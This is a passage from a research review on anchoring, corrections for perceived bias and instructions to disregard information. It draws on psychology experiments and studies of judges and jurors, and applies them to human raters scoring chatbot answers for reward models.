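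A later experiment suggests that the difference matters for instructions. In *Anchoring and Judgment Bias*, Berg and Moss (2022) explicitly told people to disregard a number the experimenter had supplied. People managed to disregard a relatively low anchor but not a relatively high one. Overall, those who received the instruction showed less anchoring, which fits the partial reduction that the averages in Study 5 suggest. Low anchors may be easier to set aside, or they may have had less influence to begin with, so that a small correction was enough. On a rating scale from 0 to 100, where scores often cluster near the top, low anchors might instead be harder to disregard, because a low suggested score would have more room to move the rating than a high one.

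The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes the effect as extremely robust, with estimates typically moving towards the anchor even when people deliberately work against it. Whether a better instruction could weaken the effect depends partly on how anchors work. In Chapman and Johnson's account, an anchor makes people think more of the features it shares with the thing they are judging and less of its other features. A rater who sees a high score would then notice more of an answer's strengths, and subtracting points afterwards would not change that. If people instead start at the anchor and stop adjusting too early, telling them to keep adjusting might help.

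Neither explanation is secure. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that people adjust gradually away from an anchor and should therefore stay closer to it when they have less time. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, time limits did not increase anchoring. They also report that other researchers have falsified selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind information consistent with it, which is much like Chapman and Johnson's account. Someone writing a warning today can tell raters that anchors tend to pull judgements towards them, but not which mental step to undo.

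### Which anchoring effects replicate

Anchoring replicated better than almost any other effect in one of psychology's first large replication projects. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). They used four anchoring questions, including the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest. Estimates from people given high and low anchors differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question, and the difference was significant in the expected direction in every sample.

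Those anchors were not arbitrary, however. Participants who read that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants guessed about 1 million on average, while those who read that it has fewer than 5 million guessed about 3 million. Both statements are true, and someone who does not know the population might reasonably take a hint from the limit the researcher chose. A score suggested by a language model is closer to these anchors than to a number from a wheel, since it may contain some information about the answer's quality.

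Results for irrelevant numbers are weaker. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that numbers that happen to be part of a scene can affect estimates, but Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, found no such effect when they repeated one of the experiments with a much larger sample. According to *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, only a handful of published studies provided evidence that anchors change what people will pay for products. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) generated anchors by rolling dice in front of 79 students and found no effect on the prices at which the students would sell goods. Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) also found no effect when they used dice and a bottle of wine.

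The 1996 experiments include both kinds of anchoring. The ink-colour check in Study 2 and the handwriting task in Study 3 depend on numbers that people had no reason to connect with the question, so their results deserve more caution. In Study 5 every anchored student compared the ID number directly with the quantity to be estimated, as in the standard procedure that dates from the wheel experiment. Its findings about warnings and denials are therefore more reliable, although neither of the two large replication projects repeated the warnings or the comparison of people who denied an influence.

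The format of the judgement also matters. Röseler and colleagues found strong anchoring when people typed in the lengths of rivers, with high anchors producing estimates that averaged 1,567 kilometres more than low ones. The results were mixed when people estimated distances between cities on a visual scale. The researchers found no anchoring effect when people had only two possible responses, in a task about whether a grid contained more of the letter b or d. Evidence from typed numerical estimates may therefore be a poor guide to raters who move a slider or choose the better of two chatbot answers.

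## A pain-rating experiment where those who denied influence showed none

Lewinson and Katz (2020), in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, had people rate pain from 0 to 10, which is closer to what raters of AI output do than guessing the number of physicians in a phone book. Their result seems to contradict the 1996 experiments. An arbitrary number shifted people's ratings, but they found the effect only among people who said the number had influenced them. If that is right, a rater who denies being swayed by a number may be correct.

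### A rigged wheel and a man with leg pain

Lewinson and Katz recruited 516 people in one day in May 2018 through Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped those who misremembered what they had spun, gave nonsensical answers, seemed to have taken part twice or left partway through, and analysed the answers of the remaining 385. Everyone read about Steve, whose leg was shattered in a car crash. After several operations and months of rehabilitation, he still had chronic pain and needed a cane.

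The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Two groups spun a virtual wheel numbered 0 to 10, which always stopped at 8 for one group and at 2 for the other. Both groups recalled the number, said whether it was higher than, lower than or equal to Steve's pain on a typical day, and then rated that pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst possible). The third group spun a wheel of letters, which stopped at C or I, before rating the pain. The fourth group rated it without spinning a wheel.

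| What people saw before rating | Median rating | Mean rating | Said it influenced them | Said it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel stopping at 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 36 | 66 |
| Wheel stopping at 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 19 | 74 |
| Wheel of letters | 7 | 6.6 | 17 | 85 |
| No wheel | 7 | 6.9 | 19 | 67 |

The means can be calculated from the published counts of each rating. People in the no-wheel group answered the question about influence after spinning a wheel that stopped at 8 and rating Steve's pain again. The published counts for two of the groups disagree by one person, which doesn't affect the argument.

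People who spun an 8 gave significantly higher ratings than those who spun a 2 or a letter, but not significantly higher than those who had no wheel. People who spun a 2 gave significantly lower ratings than both control groups. Of the 102 people who spun an 8, 40 rated the pain at 8, compared with 18 of the 102 who spun a letter. Only three people who spun a 2 rated the pain at 2, presumably because Steve's story makes such a low rating implausible.

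### What the deniers' ratings show

Lewinson and Katz predicted that people would deny any influence and that the number would affect deniers as much as anyone else. About three-quarters of participants did deny it. To see whether the number had affected these participants, the researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others.

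Among people who said they had been influenced, ratings differed significantly between the groups (H = 13.64, P = 0.003), with a median of 8 when the anchor was 8 and 6 when it was 2. Among those who denied being influenced, the difference was not significant (H = 7.21, P = 0.07). Lewinson and Katz concluded that anchoring had occurred only in people who acknowledged it, contrary to the usual view that anchors work whether or not people are aware of them.

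A P value of 0.07 is weak support for the claim that the deniers were unaffected. Differences at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100 if the number had no effect on the deniers. The test was also for any difference among four groups, so it was less sensitive than directly comparing the deniers who spun an 8 with those who spun a 2.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of that comparison. If the people who admitted an influence had mean ratings equal to their medians, 8 after an 8 and 6 after a 2, the deniers must have averaged about 6.6 and 6.1 to produce the overall means in the table. This half-point gap is uncertain because means and medians can differ. If the people who admitted being influenced by a 2 averaged 5, for example, the gap would shrink to about a quarter of a point. Even so, the deniers may have moved a little in the expected direction.

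### Working backwards from the answer

Like the students in 1996, people answered the question about influence after giving their rating, so they could have inferred the influence from the rating. Someone who spun an 8 might conclude that the number had influenced her if she had also answered 8, but not if she had answered 6. Lewinson and Katz acknowledge this possibility, and several of their results fit it.

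Seventeen people, about one in six, said a letter had influenced their rating, although a letter offers no obvious hint about a score out of 10 and probably had no effect. Lewinson and Katz suggest that these people assumed the researchers would not have asked about the letter if it were irrelevant.

About 35 per cent of people who saw an 8 on the wheel admitted an influence, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw a 2, even though the 2 seems to have moved ratings further. The mean rating was about 0.7 points lower after a 2 and 0.35 points higher after an 8 than in the two control groups combined. People who read Steve's story tended to rate his pain at around 7 anyway, so those who saw an 8 were more likely to find that their answer matched the wheel.

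The no-wheel group provides the most direct evidence, because its members had rated the pain before they saw a number. They then reread the story, spun an 8 and rated the pain again. The 19 who said the number had influenced them gave higher second ratings than those who denied it (P = 0.02), but these did not differ significantly from their own first ratings (P = 0.48). Lewinson and Katz note that these people may have thought the pain was worse from the start. With only 19 people, the test could have missed a small change, and seeing an 8 may have discouraged some from lowering their rating.

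Some of the reports could still be accurate. Lewinson and Katz point out that inattentive participants may have used the number on the wheel because it was fresh in their minds, then truthfully said that it had influenced them. That would explain the many ratings of exactly 8 and mean that many of the people who denied being influenced were right. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the one in which people worked backwards from their answers to decide whether they had been influenced.

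### How a false denial can look true

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cal would rate the pain at 5, 6 and 7 without seeing a number, for a control mean of 6. Seeing an 8 raises each rating by one point, to 6, 7 and 8. Ben and Cal notice that their ratings are close to 8 and say the number influenced them. Ana denies it because her 6 seems too far from 8. Her denial looks correct because her rating equals the control mean, but the number raised her rating as much as it raised the others'.

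Now suppose they had seen a 2 instead, and that it lowered each rating by one point.

| Rater | Rating with no number | Rating after an 8 | Admits influence? | Rating after a 2 | Admits influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | No | 4 | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Cal | 7 | 8 | Yes | 6 | No |

If each group in an experiment had many people like Ana, Ben and Cal, those who denied being influenced would average 6 after either number, as if the number had no effect on them. Those who admitted an influence would average 7.5 after an 8 and 4.5 after a 2, a gap of 3 points, though the true gap for everyone is 2. This happens because different people deny the influence in each group. After an 8, the deniers are people like Ana, who would have given a low rating anyway, and after a 2 they are people like Cal, who would have given a high one.

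In the 1996 experiments, selection of this kind should have lowered the mean estimate among participants who denied being influenced, but in the last experiment their estimates still averaged 365 physicians, against 219 in the control group. Such a gap is evidence that some of the denials were wrong, because selection would shrink it. When there is no gap, the denials may be true, or selection may have hidden the influence.

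The type of question may partly explain why the two studies got different results. A rater who moves towards an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 will often end up at or next to 8, and can easily see the match. A student who raises her guess from 200 physicians to 350 is still far from 1,930 and has little reason to suspect that the number affected her.

Lewinson and Katz offer another explanation, that their anchors were both irrelevant and random, while those in earlier studies were not completely random. But Wilson and colleagues told students that the ID numbers were randomly chosen, so participants in both studies had reason to think the number was arbitrary.

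### Testing the same person many times

A better test would measure the influence on each rater separately. Each rater would rate many patients and see a high number before a random half of them. Researchers could then check whether raters who report more influence are more influenced, and whether those who report none are unaffected.

This would take many ratings from each person. Suppose one person's ratings of different patients have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 20 ratings in each condition, the 95 per cent margin of error for the estimated influence on her ratings would be about 0.9 points either way, so an influence of one point would be hard to distinguish from almost none. With 100 in each condition, the margin would fall to about 0.4 points.

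Even then, researchers could not look only at the cases where she denied an influence. If she judges influence by comparing her answer with the number, she will deny it when the two happen to be far apart, and the selection problem will return. Researchers would need to compare her overall report with the overall influence on her. They could also apply Nisbett and Wilson's check by testing whether outside observers shown her answers and the numbers could guess the influence as well as she did.

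In the seemingly simpler design where people give a rating, see a number and then rate again, the first rating can itself act as an anchor. People can also see how far their rating moved, so they need no insight to report the change.

Researchers have made person-by-person comparisons for other kinds of influence. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues modelled how each person chose between options such as homes to rent, then compared the model with that person's own account. Unlike an anchor, however, the features of a home are supposed to affect the choice.

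Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026), in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, came closer by including a cue people knew was useless. In each round, participants saw six sources predict whether the correct colour was red or blue, and the percentage chance that each source was right. Sources marked 50 per cent were no better than a coin toss, and the researchers told participants to ignore them. The sources and their predictions varied at random between rounds, so the researchers could estimate how much each person relied on the useless ones.

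Participants did not fully ignore the useless sources. In the two experiments that asked about influence, each with 32 people, one extra useless prediction of a colour raised the odds of choosing that colour by about 40 per cent in one and 32 per cent in the other. People relied on the useless sources about as much in a similar experiment without those questions, so asking about influence did not seem to help.

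After each choice, participants rated how much one type of source had influenced them, on a scale with "no influence" in the middle. They reported more influence from the useless sources when more of those sources had agreed with their choice. Ota and colleagues took this as evidence that people knew the useless sources had biased them. But someone who chose red after seeing three useless predictions of red could have arrived at her rating by counting the matches.

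The comparison between people avoids some of this difficulty. If people have insight into their own choices, those who relied more on the useless sources should have given ratings that rose more steeply with the number of matches. Ota and colleagues found this relationship in one experiment (P < 0.05) but not in the other (P = 0.34). With 32 people in each experiment, these mixed results are too little evidence to say whether people can tell how much a useless cue sways them.

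Broader evidence suggests that people's reports of what influenced them contain some information. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people in two studies covering 11 biases, including anchoring and the halo effect. Across the tasks, the influence people reported correlated at 0.3 to 0.45 with the influence the researchers measured. They describe many participants as having near-perfect awareness, and argue that people are not inherently unaware of their biases.

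These results are evidence against dismissing every denial, but they don't show that a denial means no influence. If everyone reported exactly half the influence on them, the correlation would be perfect but every report would be too low. The correlations also combine all the biases, so people may be better or worse at recognising the effect of an anchor than the overall figures suggest.

People may also underestimate an influence because they think it should not have affected them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms, and later rated the biased one as less influential than the accurate one. Yet the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Comparing these changes requires a common scale, and the researchers constructed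 one in two ways and found no significant difference with either.

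## Correcting too far or in the wrong direction

A rater who accepts that a cue may have swayed her still has to decide which way to change her judgement, and by how much. Psychologists call it assimilation when a judgement moves towards its context and contrast when it moves away. Anchoring is a form of assimilation, since a high number pulls estimates up. An example of contrast is a mediocre chatbot answer getting a lower score because the one before it was excellent. The two are easy to confuse once people start correcting, because a rater who overcorrects for assimilation ends up further from the context than if she had never seen it, which looks the same as contrast.

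### A reminder that reversed an effect

In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) tested what happens when people think back to the source of an influence. They used priming, in which one task brings to mind an idea that may affect a later, apparently unrelated task. Eighty-three students listened to ten tones, each with a word before and after it. They marked each tone as high or low and wrote down the word that came before it. Four of these words were adjectives. Some students heard adjectives meaning something like "friendly" or "helpful", and the others heard ones meaning something like "dishonourable". Everyone then searched a list of 104 numbers for those divisible by 7.

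Half the students spent 40 seconds answering four questions about the tone task, such as how many adjectives and nouns they had heard. The questions reminded them of the words but did not mention bias. Everyone then heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who gave some exam questions to a friend who had already failed once. Thomas could seem helpful or dishonest. The students rated him on two nine-point scales and described him in a sentence or less, and two judges rated how favourable each description was. The researchers dropped two students who mentioned the possible influence when questioned, leaving about 20 in each group.

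| Judgement of Thomas (higher is more favourable) | Reminder | After friendly words | After dishonourable words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable, 1 to 9 | No | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| Likeable, 1 to 9 | Yes | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |
| Friendly, not dishonest, 1 to 9 | No | 6.15 | 4.60 | +1.55 |
| Friendly, not dishonest, 1 to 9 | Yes | 5.65 | 6.91 | −1.26 |
| Own description, 1 to 5 | No | 2.87 | 1.85 | +1.02 |
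| Own description, 1 to 5 | Yes | 2.55 | 2.57 | −0.02 |

Students liked Thomas more after friendly words than after dishonourable ones when they got no reminder, and less when they got one. Both differences were statistically significant. In the students' own descriptions, the reminder removed the difference but did not reverse it. Strack and colleagues write in their discussion that they had not predicted the reversal, although they present it as the hypothesis in their results section.

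They think the students probably guessed that the words had pushed their judgement one way and adjusted too far the other. The experiment had no group that heard only neutral words, so it can't show directly who overcorrected. But if each set of words pulled ratings in its own direction, students who had heard neither would have rated Thomas's likeability somewhere between 4.95 and 6.10. The reminded students who rated him at 6.95 would then have overshot by at least 0.85 points, while those who rated him at 5.60 might have been about right. The reminder may also have made students more generous, since those who were reminded gave higher ratings overall, though this result was borderline.

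Contrast can also arise without any correction. In the model Bless and Schwarz (2010) describe, information people use to form their picture of something produces assimilation, and information they use to form the standard they compare it with produces contrast. A student who had just recalled several words for dishonourable behaviour might have compared Thomas with people who deserved those words, and so judged him more favourably.

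Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways to correct a judgement. People can work it out again without the suspect information, or keep their impression and change only the answer they give. The second way leaves the impression intact, so the influence can still show up in related judgements. For example, a rater who suspects that an answer's confident tone impressed her might take five points off its overall score but still overrate its accuracy.

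### Correcting by theory

Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed the flexible correction model in the 1990s to explain how people decide how far, and in which direction, to correct a judgement. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) sets out its steps. A person first has to be motivated and able to look for possible biases, and has to find one. She then consults her own theory of which way that bias pushes judgements and how strongly, or makes one up on the spot. If she is motivated and able to correct, she adjusts her judgement in the opposite direction by as much as she thinks the bias moved it.

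Wilson and Brekke give similar conditions for a reliable correction, but the flexible correction model also covers mistaken corrections. Someone can go through every step even if the bias she has in mind is weaker than she thinks, works in the opposite direction or doesn't exist.

Earlier research had often treated assimilation as the natural effect of a context, so that correcting always meant moving judgements away from the context. Petty and Wegener (1993), in an earlier paper also titled *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, challenged this in four experiments. The first showed that people expect assimilation from some contexts and contrast from others. The second used a context that people expected to produce contrast. Participants given no instruction showed contrast, while those told to correct moved their judgements towards the context.

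*Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments* (Vaughn and Weary, 2003) describes how the weather in the American Midwest seems worse to people after they think about the weather in tropical holiday spots. When Petty and Wegener asked people to correct for this bias without telling them its direction, people rated the Midwestern weather more favourably. People seem to agree on which way the bias runs. In a pilot study by Vaughn and Weary, 29 students said that being in a dream holiday spot would make an ordinary place seem less pleasant, with an average answer of −2.34 on a scale from −4 to +4.

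In further experiments published in 1995, Wegener and Petty also found, according to Petty and colleagues, that people's theories predicted the direction and size of their corrections, and that correcting could create a bias where there had been none. A theory supplied by someone else can have a similar effect. In the 1996 anchoring experiments, people who read a false warning that large numbers lower estimates gave higher estimates than people who read a correct warning.

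### What is left after a correction

If people correct by the amount they believe they were influenced, the error that remains is simple to calculate:

remaining error = true influence − believed influence

Suppose a rater would have given an answer 60 out of 100, but a suggested score has raised her judgement to 64. The true influence is +4.

| What she believes the influence was | Score after correcting | Remaining error |
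|---|---|---|
| 0 (she denies it) | 64 | +4 |
| +2 | 62 | +2 |
| +4 | 60 | 0 |
| +7 | 57 | −3 |
| −3 | 67 | +7 |

If she believes the suggestion shifted her score by +2, her correction halves the error. If she believes the shift was +7, she overcorrects, but her score still ends up slightly closer to 60 than if she had left it alone. A belief of −3 leads to the largest error. She thinks the suggestion made her too strict, perhaps because she remembers resisting it, so she adds three points to a score that was already too high.

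In this example, correcting helps whenever the believed influence is above 0 and below 8, which is twice the true influence. This range narrows as the true influence gets smaller. If the suggestion didn't move a rater at all, any correction makes her score worse.

### Correcting for an influence that may not exist

Petty and colleagues tested this last case with students at Ohio State University. In their first experiment, 120 students read a speech in favour of requiring final-year students to pass a set of general exams. An interview before the speech showed that the speaker had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival. In one version he praised Ohio State's students, and in the other he called them less mature than Michigan's. Some students were then asked not to let factors outside the speech, such as their opinion of the speaker, affect their ratings.

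Without this instruction, students were more favourable to the exams after reading the likeable speaker than the unlikeable one (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale), although the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. With the instruction, they were more favourable after reading the unlikeable speaker (0.23 against −0.07). The researchers describe this as the effect disappearing and slightly reversing. The instruction did not make students pay more attention to the speech itself, since strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones by about the same amount with or without it.

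The second experiment tested whether careful readers would correct for a bias they did not have. To encourage careful reading, the researchers told some of the 56 students that the exams might start the next year. They told the others that the exams were ten years away and gave them a seven-digit number to memorise. Among students who were not instructed to correct for bias, the distracted ones rated the exams at 12.14 after reading the likeable speaker and 6.00 after the unlikeable one, on a scale from −16 to 16. The careful readers' ratings were 9.00 and 8.43, so the speaker's manner seemed to make almost no difference to them.

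Telling readers to judge the issue only on its merits changed the ratings of both kinds of reader in much the same way. With both kinds combined, the unlikeable speaker's average rose from 7.21 to 11.64, and the likeable speaker's fell from 10.57 to 9.29. Petty and colleagues concluded that careful readers had corrected for a bias that was not there, which made the unlikeable speaker more persuasive than the likeable one.

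That conclusion depends on groups of only seven students. The published tests imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −4 to +5 points for the half-point difference among careful readers, so those students may have had a substantial bias to correct. The reversed gap of 2.35 points across all readers has a margin of error of about ±3.3 points. The experiment is good evidence that the instruction changed how the speaker affected ratings, but it can't establish that students corrected too far.

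Partway through the study, Michigan's football team beat undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. After the defeat, students reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on their ratings. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, perhaps because they feel it is justified.

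Some people correct for an influence without going too far. In Vaughn and Weary's first study, 195 students thought about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica before rating the weather in three Midwestern cities. Some first read a warning to adjust for any unwanted influence they thought might be present. Among those who read it, students who often doubted their understanding of why things happen corrected more than the others, without overshooting the ratings of a control group that had not thought about the islands. The researchers could not tell whether these students had judged the bias well or were simply cautious. The warning had no significant effect on the students with the fewest doubts.

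### What this means for an instruction to raters

Suppose the managers of a rating project tell raters not to reward answers for being long. One rater has been checking each answer's accuracy closely, and length has made no difference to her scores. The instruction makes her suspect that length has influenced her, so she starts taking a few points off long answers, which adds error to scores that had none. If enough raters do the same, a reward model trained on their scores could learn to favour short answers even when a question needs a long one.

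The managers might not notice an overcorrection. They would see the link between length and score weaken after the instruction and could take this as a success, because they don't know how much of the original link was bias. Longer answers may have scored higher partly because they were more complete.

Raters may also correct unevenly. Strack and colleagues' reminder changed ratings more after dishonourable words than after friendly ones, and in both exam experiments students corrected mainly for the unlikeable speaker. Strack and colleagues cite Robert Wyer and his associates, who had found the same asymmetry in earlier studies and suspected that people assume others generally deserve favourable ratings, and so believe that negative information has influenced their judgement more than positive information. If that also applies to chatbots, an instruction to ignore tone might raise the scores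 of curt answers more than it lowers the scores of friendly ones.

### Small samples, priming and the wish to please

Priming studies have often failed to replicate, which weakens the Thomas experiment in particular. In a well-known 1979 study with only four people in each group, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences and then rate a man who behaved in an ambiguously hostile way. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The *Registered Replication Report* by McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017) repeated the main comparison with 5,610 people in 22 laboratories and found a difference of 0.08 points.

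The replication took place in large lecture halls, where people may have been distracted, so McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tested the effect again in 2021, mostly in laboratories. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* reports differences of 0.09 standard deviations with the earlier materials and 0.06 with new ones, neither of them significant. The study excluded people who suspected that the sentences had affected their ratings, so corrections by suspicious participants are unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

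The problem extends beyond hostile sentences. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* reviewed 70 close replications and found that only 17 per cent, or about 12, had a significant result in the original direction. Eighteen of the replications involved an original author, and 12 of those produced a significant effect, so few or none of the other 52 did.

If trait words barely affect how people judge a stranger, much of the difference between Strack and colleagues' unreminded groups may have been chance. The reversal among reminded students may also have been chance, or those students may have corrected for an influence they only imagined. These doubts apply less to the experiments on holiday weather and the unlikeable speaker, because their cues were conspicuous, but the exam experiments had small samples.

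Participants may also have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. This is less likely in the Thomas experiment, where the reminder did not mention bias and no student volunteered a suspicion about the study's purpose. It is a greater concern in the exam experiments, where researchers told students what to ignore. Petty and Wegener's fourth experiment in 1993 produced the same corrections with subtler cues. This makes simple obedience less plausible, although participants can infer what the researcher expects even from a subtle cue.

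A rater might take five points off a score because she believes she was biased or because she wants to please her manager. Her reason doesn't change how accurate that score is, but it affects how far results from students apply to paid raters, who may have more to gain from appearing to follow instructions.

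## Judges and jurors told to disregard evidence

Most participants in the anchoring and correction experiments were students with no training in setting information aside, but judges and jurors have a duty to do it. When a witness in an American trial mentions inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells the jury to disregard it. In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge may have to examine evidence before excluding it and then reach a verdict as if she had never seen it. Appeal courts generally presume that judges can do this.

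### Seven cases for sitting judges

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this presumption in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). They recruited 265 sitting judges at five judicial education conferences, where the average experience on the bench ranged from about 7 to 14 years. The judges decided short invented cases anonymously. For each case, one group read a version with the inadmissible information and another read one without it.

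In one case, a schoolteacher had lost his right arm after a delivery company's truck hit him, and the judge had to set the damages. Some judges read that his lawyer had demanded $175,000 in failed settlement talks before the trial, and others read that the demand was $10 million. Their materials included a reminder that the talks were not admissible evidence. In most of the other cases, judges first ruled on whether they could use the information. The last column of the table leaves out those who ruled that they could.

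| What judges had to disregard | Decision | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Mean damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Mean damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
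| Injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Median damages | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Mean sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search found | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The effect of the fraud convictions was borderline (P = 0.075), and neither the search nor the confession had a detectable effect. The other differences were statistically significant. A few very large awards exaggerate the settlement demands' effect on the mean award. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

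In a contract dispute, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit, but on tape he told his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Of the 36 judges who read what he told his lawyer, 24 ruled that the conversation was privileged, so they could not use it against him. Only 7 of those 24 found in his favour.

Differences between the judges who excluded the tape and those who admitted it may explain part of the gap between the first group and the control group, but they cannot explain all of it. Suppose the tape had no effect on the two-thirds who excluded it, and 29 per cent of them would have found for the consultant anyway. Then 108 per cent of the remaining third would have had to find for him to bring the overall figure up to the control group's 56 per cent. The same calculation for the sexual history gives 127 per cent. Both figures are impossible, so the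 excluded information probably did affect the judges who excluded it, though sampling error leaves some room for doubt.

The sentencing case has less of this problem. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had told prosecutors that he also helped his cousin make the drug, and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend tried out the batches. The prosecution had promised not to use what he told them, then asked for a longer sentence because of it. Thirteen of 15 judges refused the request. Only 6 of those 13 gave him the 78-month minimum, although no judge in the control group gave him more. The other seven could lengthen his sentence without formally granting the request, because the guidelines allowed up to 97 months.

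These comparisons don't give a residual share because no group was simply free to use the information. The closest is the 12 who admitted the tape, 3 of whom (25 per cent) found for the consultant. Using them as the comparison group would put the residual share at 0.86, but that estimate depends on a very small group who chose to admit the tape.

The experiments did not test denials either, although some judges anticipated the difficulty of disregarding evidence. In the contract case, several wrote that they would withdraw, and one added a box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it.

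### When judges set the information aside

The confession case is the best evidence that judges can disregard important information. Police questioned a robbery suspect for two hours after he had twice asked for a lawyer. He then wrote a confession that included a detail they had not told him, that the robber had dropped his mask and gun outside the shop. All but one of the 54 judges who read this excluded the confession, and they convicted him about as often as judges who had not read the confession.

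The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points fewer convictions to 18 points more, so the confession may have had some influence. But judges free to use such a detailed confession would presumably have convicted the defendant most of the time, so even an 18-point increase would be a small part of the effect it could have had.

In the search case, an officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Judges in the control group decided whether to give him a warrant to search the boot. The others learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found drugs and a murder weapon, and they decided whether he had good enough grounds before the search. Knowing an outcome usually makes it seem more predictable, but these judges showed little sign of that. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have used a rule of thumb about officers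 who say they smelled drugs, which would reduce the outcome's influence on their decisions. The interval for the difference between the groups is also wide, from about 14 points lower to 22 points higher.

Wistrich and colleagues could not explain why judges did better in these two cases. Both cases involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubted that judges take those rights more seriously than a client's privilege. They noted that a higher court is more likely to review a conviction or a ruling on a search than an award of damages. Judges may be more careful when someone will check their decision, but this is a guess, because there were only seven cases and they differed in many other ways.

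It is also unclear what judges did with the confession. They may have kept it from affecting how they saw the other evidence. Or, as Wistrich and colleagues suggest, they may have become surer of the man's guilt and demanded stronger proof to compensate. The second method is a correction and, like other corrections, can be too large or too small.

Experience did not seem to protect judges from the information that did affect them. Where the researchers tested for this, they found no significant sign that longer-serving judges were less influenced. They also describe an earlier experiment by Landsman and Rakos (1994), in which inadmissible evidence affected judges about as much as it affected members of the public eligible for jury service.

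### How much influence remains among jurors

Researchers have studied jurors far more often than judges, usually by asking students or other adults to read or watch an invented trial. In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), Steblay and colleagues combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it favoured, and an instruction to disregard it did not eliminate the effect. They describe the remaining effect as small but quite robust, in a passage quoted by Stetson University (2025). The remaining effect could still be a large share of the original effect, which may itself have been small.

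Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible, though this seems to depend on the reason. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was obtained illegally.

A more recent preregistered experiment could not test whether an instruction to disregard evidence works, because the evidence had no measurable influence on verdicts. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) had 624 people read about a man who killed someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. People who read about his old criminal conviction without any objection were no more likely to convict him than people who never read about it (P = 0.82). Those instructed to disregard the old conviction convicted him about as often as those who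 read about it without the instruction. Sandberg and colleagues treat this as further evidence that instructions fail, though they acknowledge that there was no measurable influence to remove.

One group also received four additions to the instruction. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant, and participants promised to disregard inadmissible evidence and gave advice to future jurors. This group convicted less often than those who had only the instruction, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (P = 0.049). It had the lowest conviction rate of any group, including people who never read about the old conviction, so the additions may simply have made people more lenient.

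In other studies of jurors, instructions to disregard evidence had effects ranging from removing its influence completely to increasing it. Wistrich and colleagues cite experiments in which the instructions had no effect. In one of these, *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), 288 people watched a videotaped trial. In other experiments, people overcorrected and favoured the side that had objected to the evidence.

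Three experiments that Wistrich and colleagues describe have all the groups needed to calculate a residual share. In the earliest, reported by Broeder (1959), 30 mock juries heard a recorded case about a car accident and learned whether the driver had insurance. In a second, by Golding and Hauselt (1994), someone secretly working for the researchers told students something unpleasant about a teaching assistant and later asked some of them to disregard it. The students then rated how nice the teaching assistant was from 1 to 10.

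*Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997) reports the remaining experiment. Students read a weak murder case, and some also read incriminating remarks that the defendant had made in a wiretapped phone call. The judge either allowed the recording or told these students to disregard it, and the reason for disregarding it was either that the police had no warrant or that it was too hard to hear.

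| Information and reason for disregarding it | Never received it | Free to use it | Told to disregard it | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
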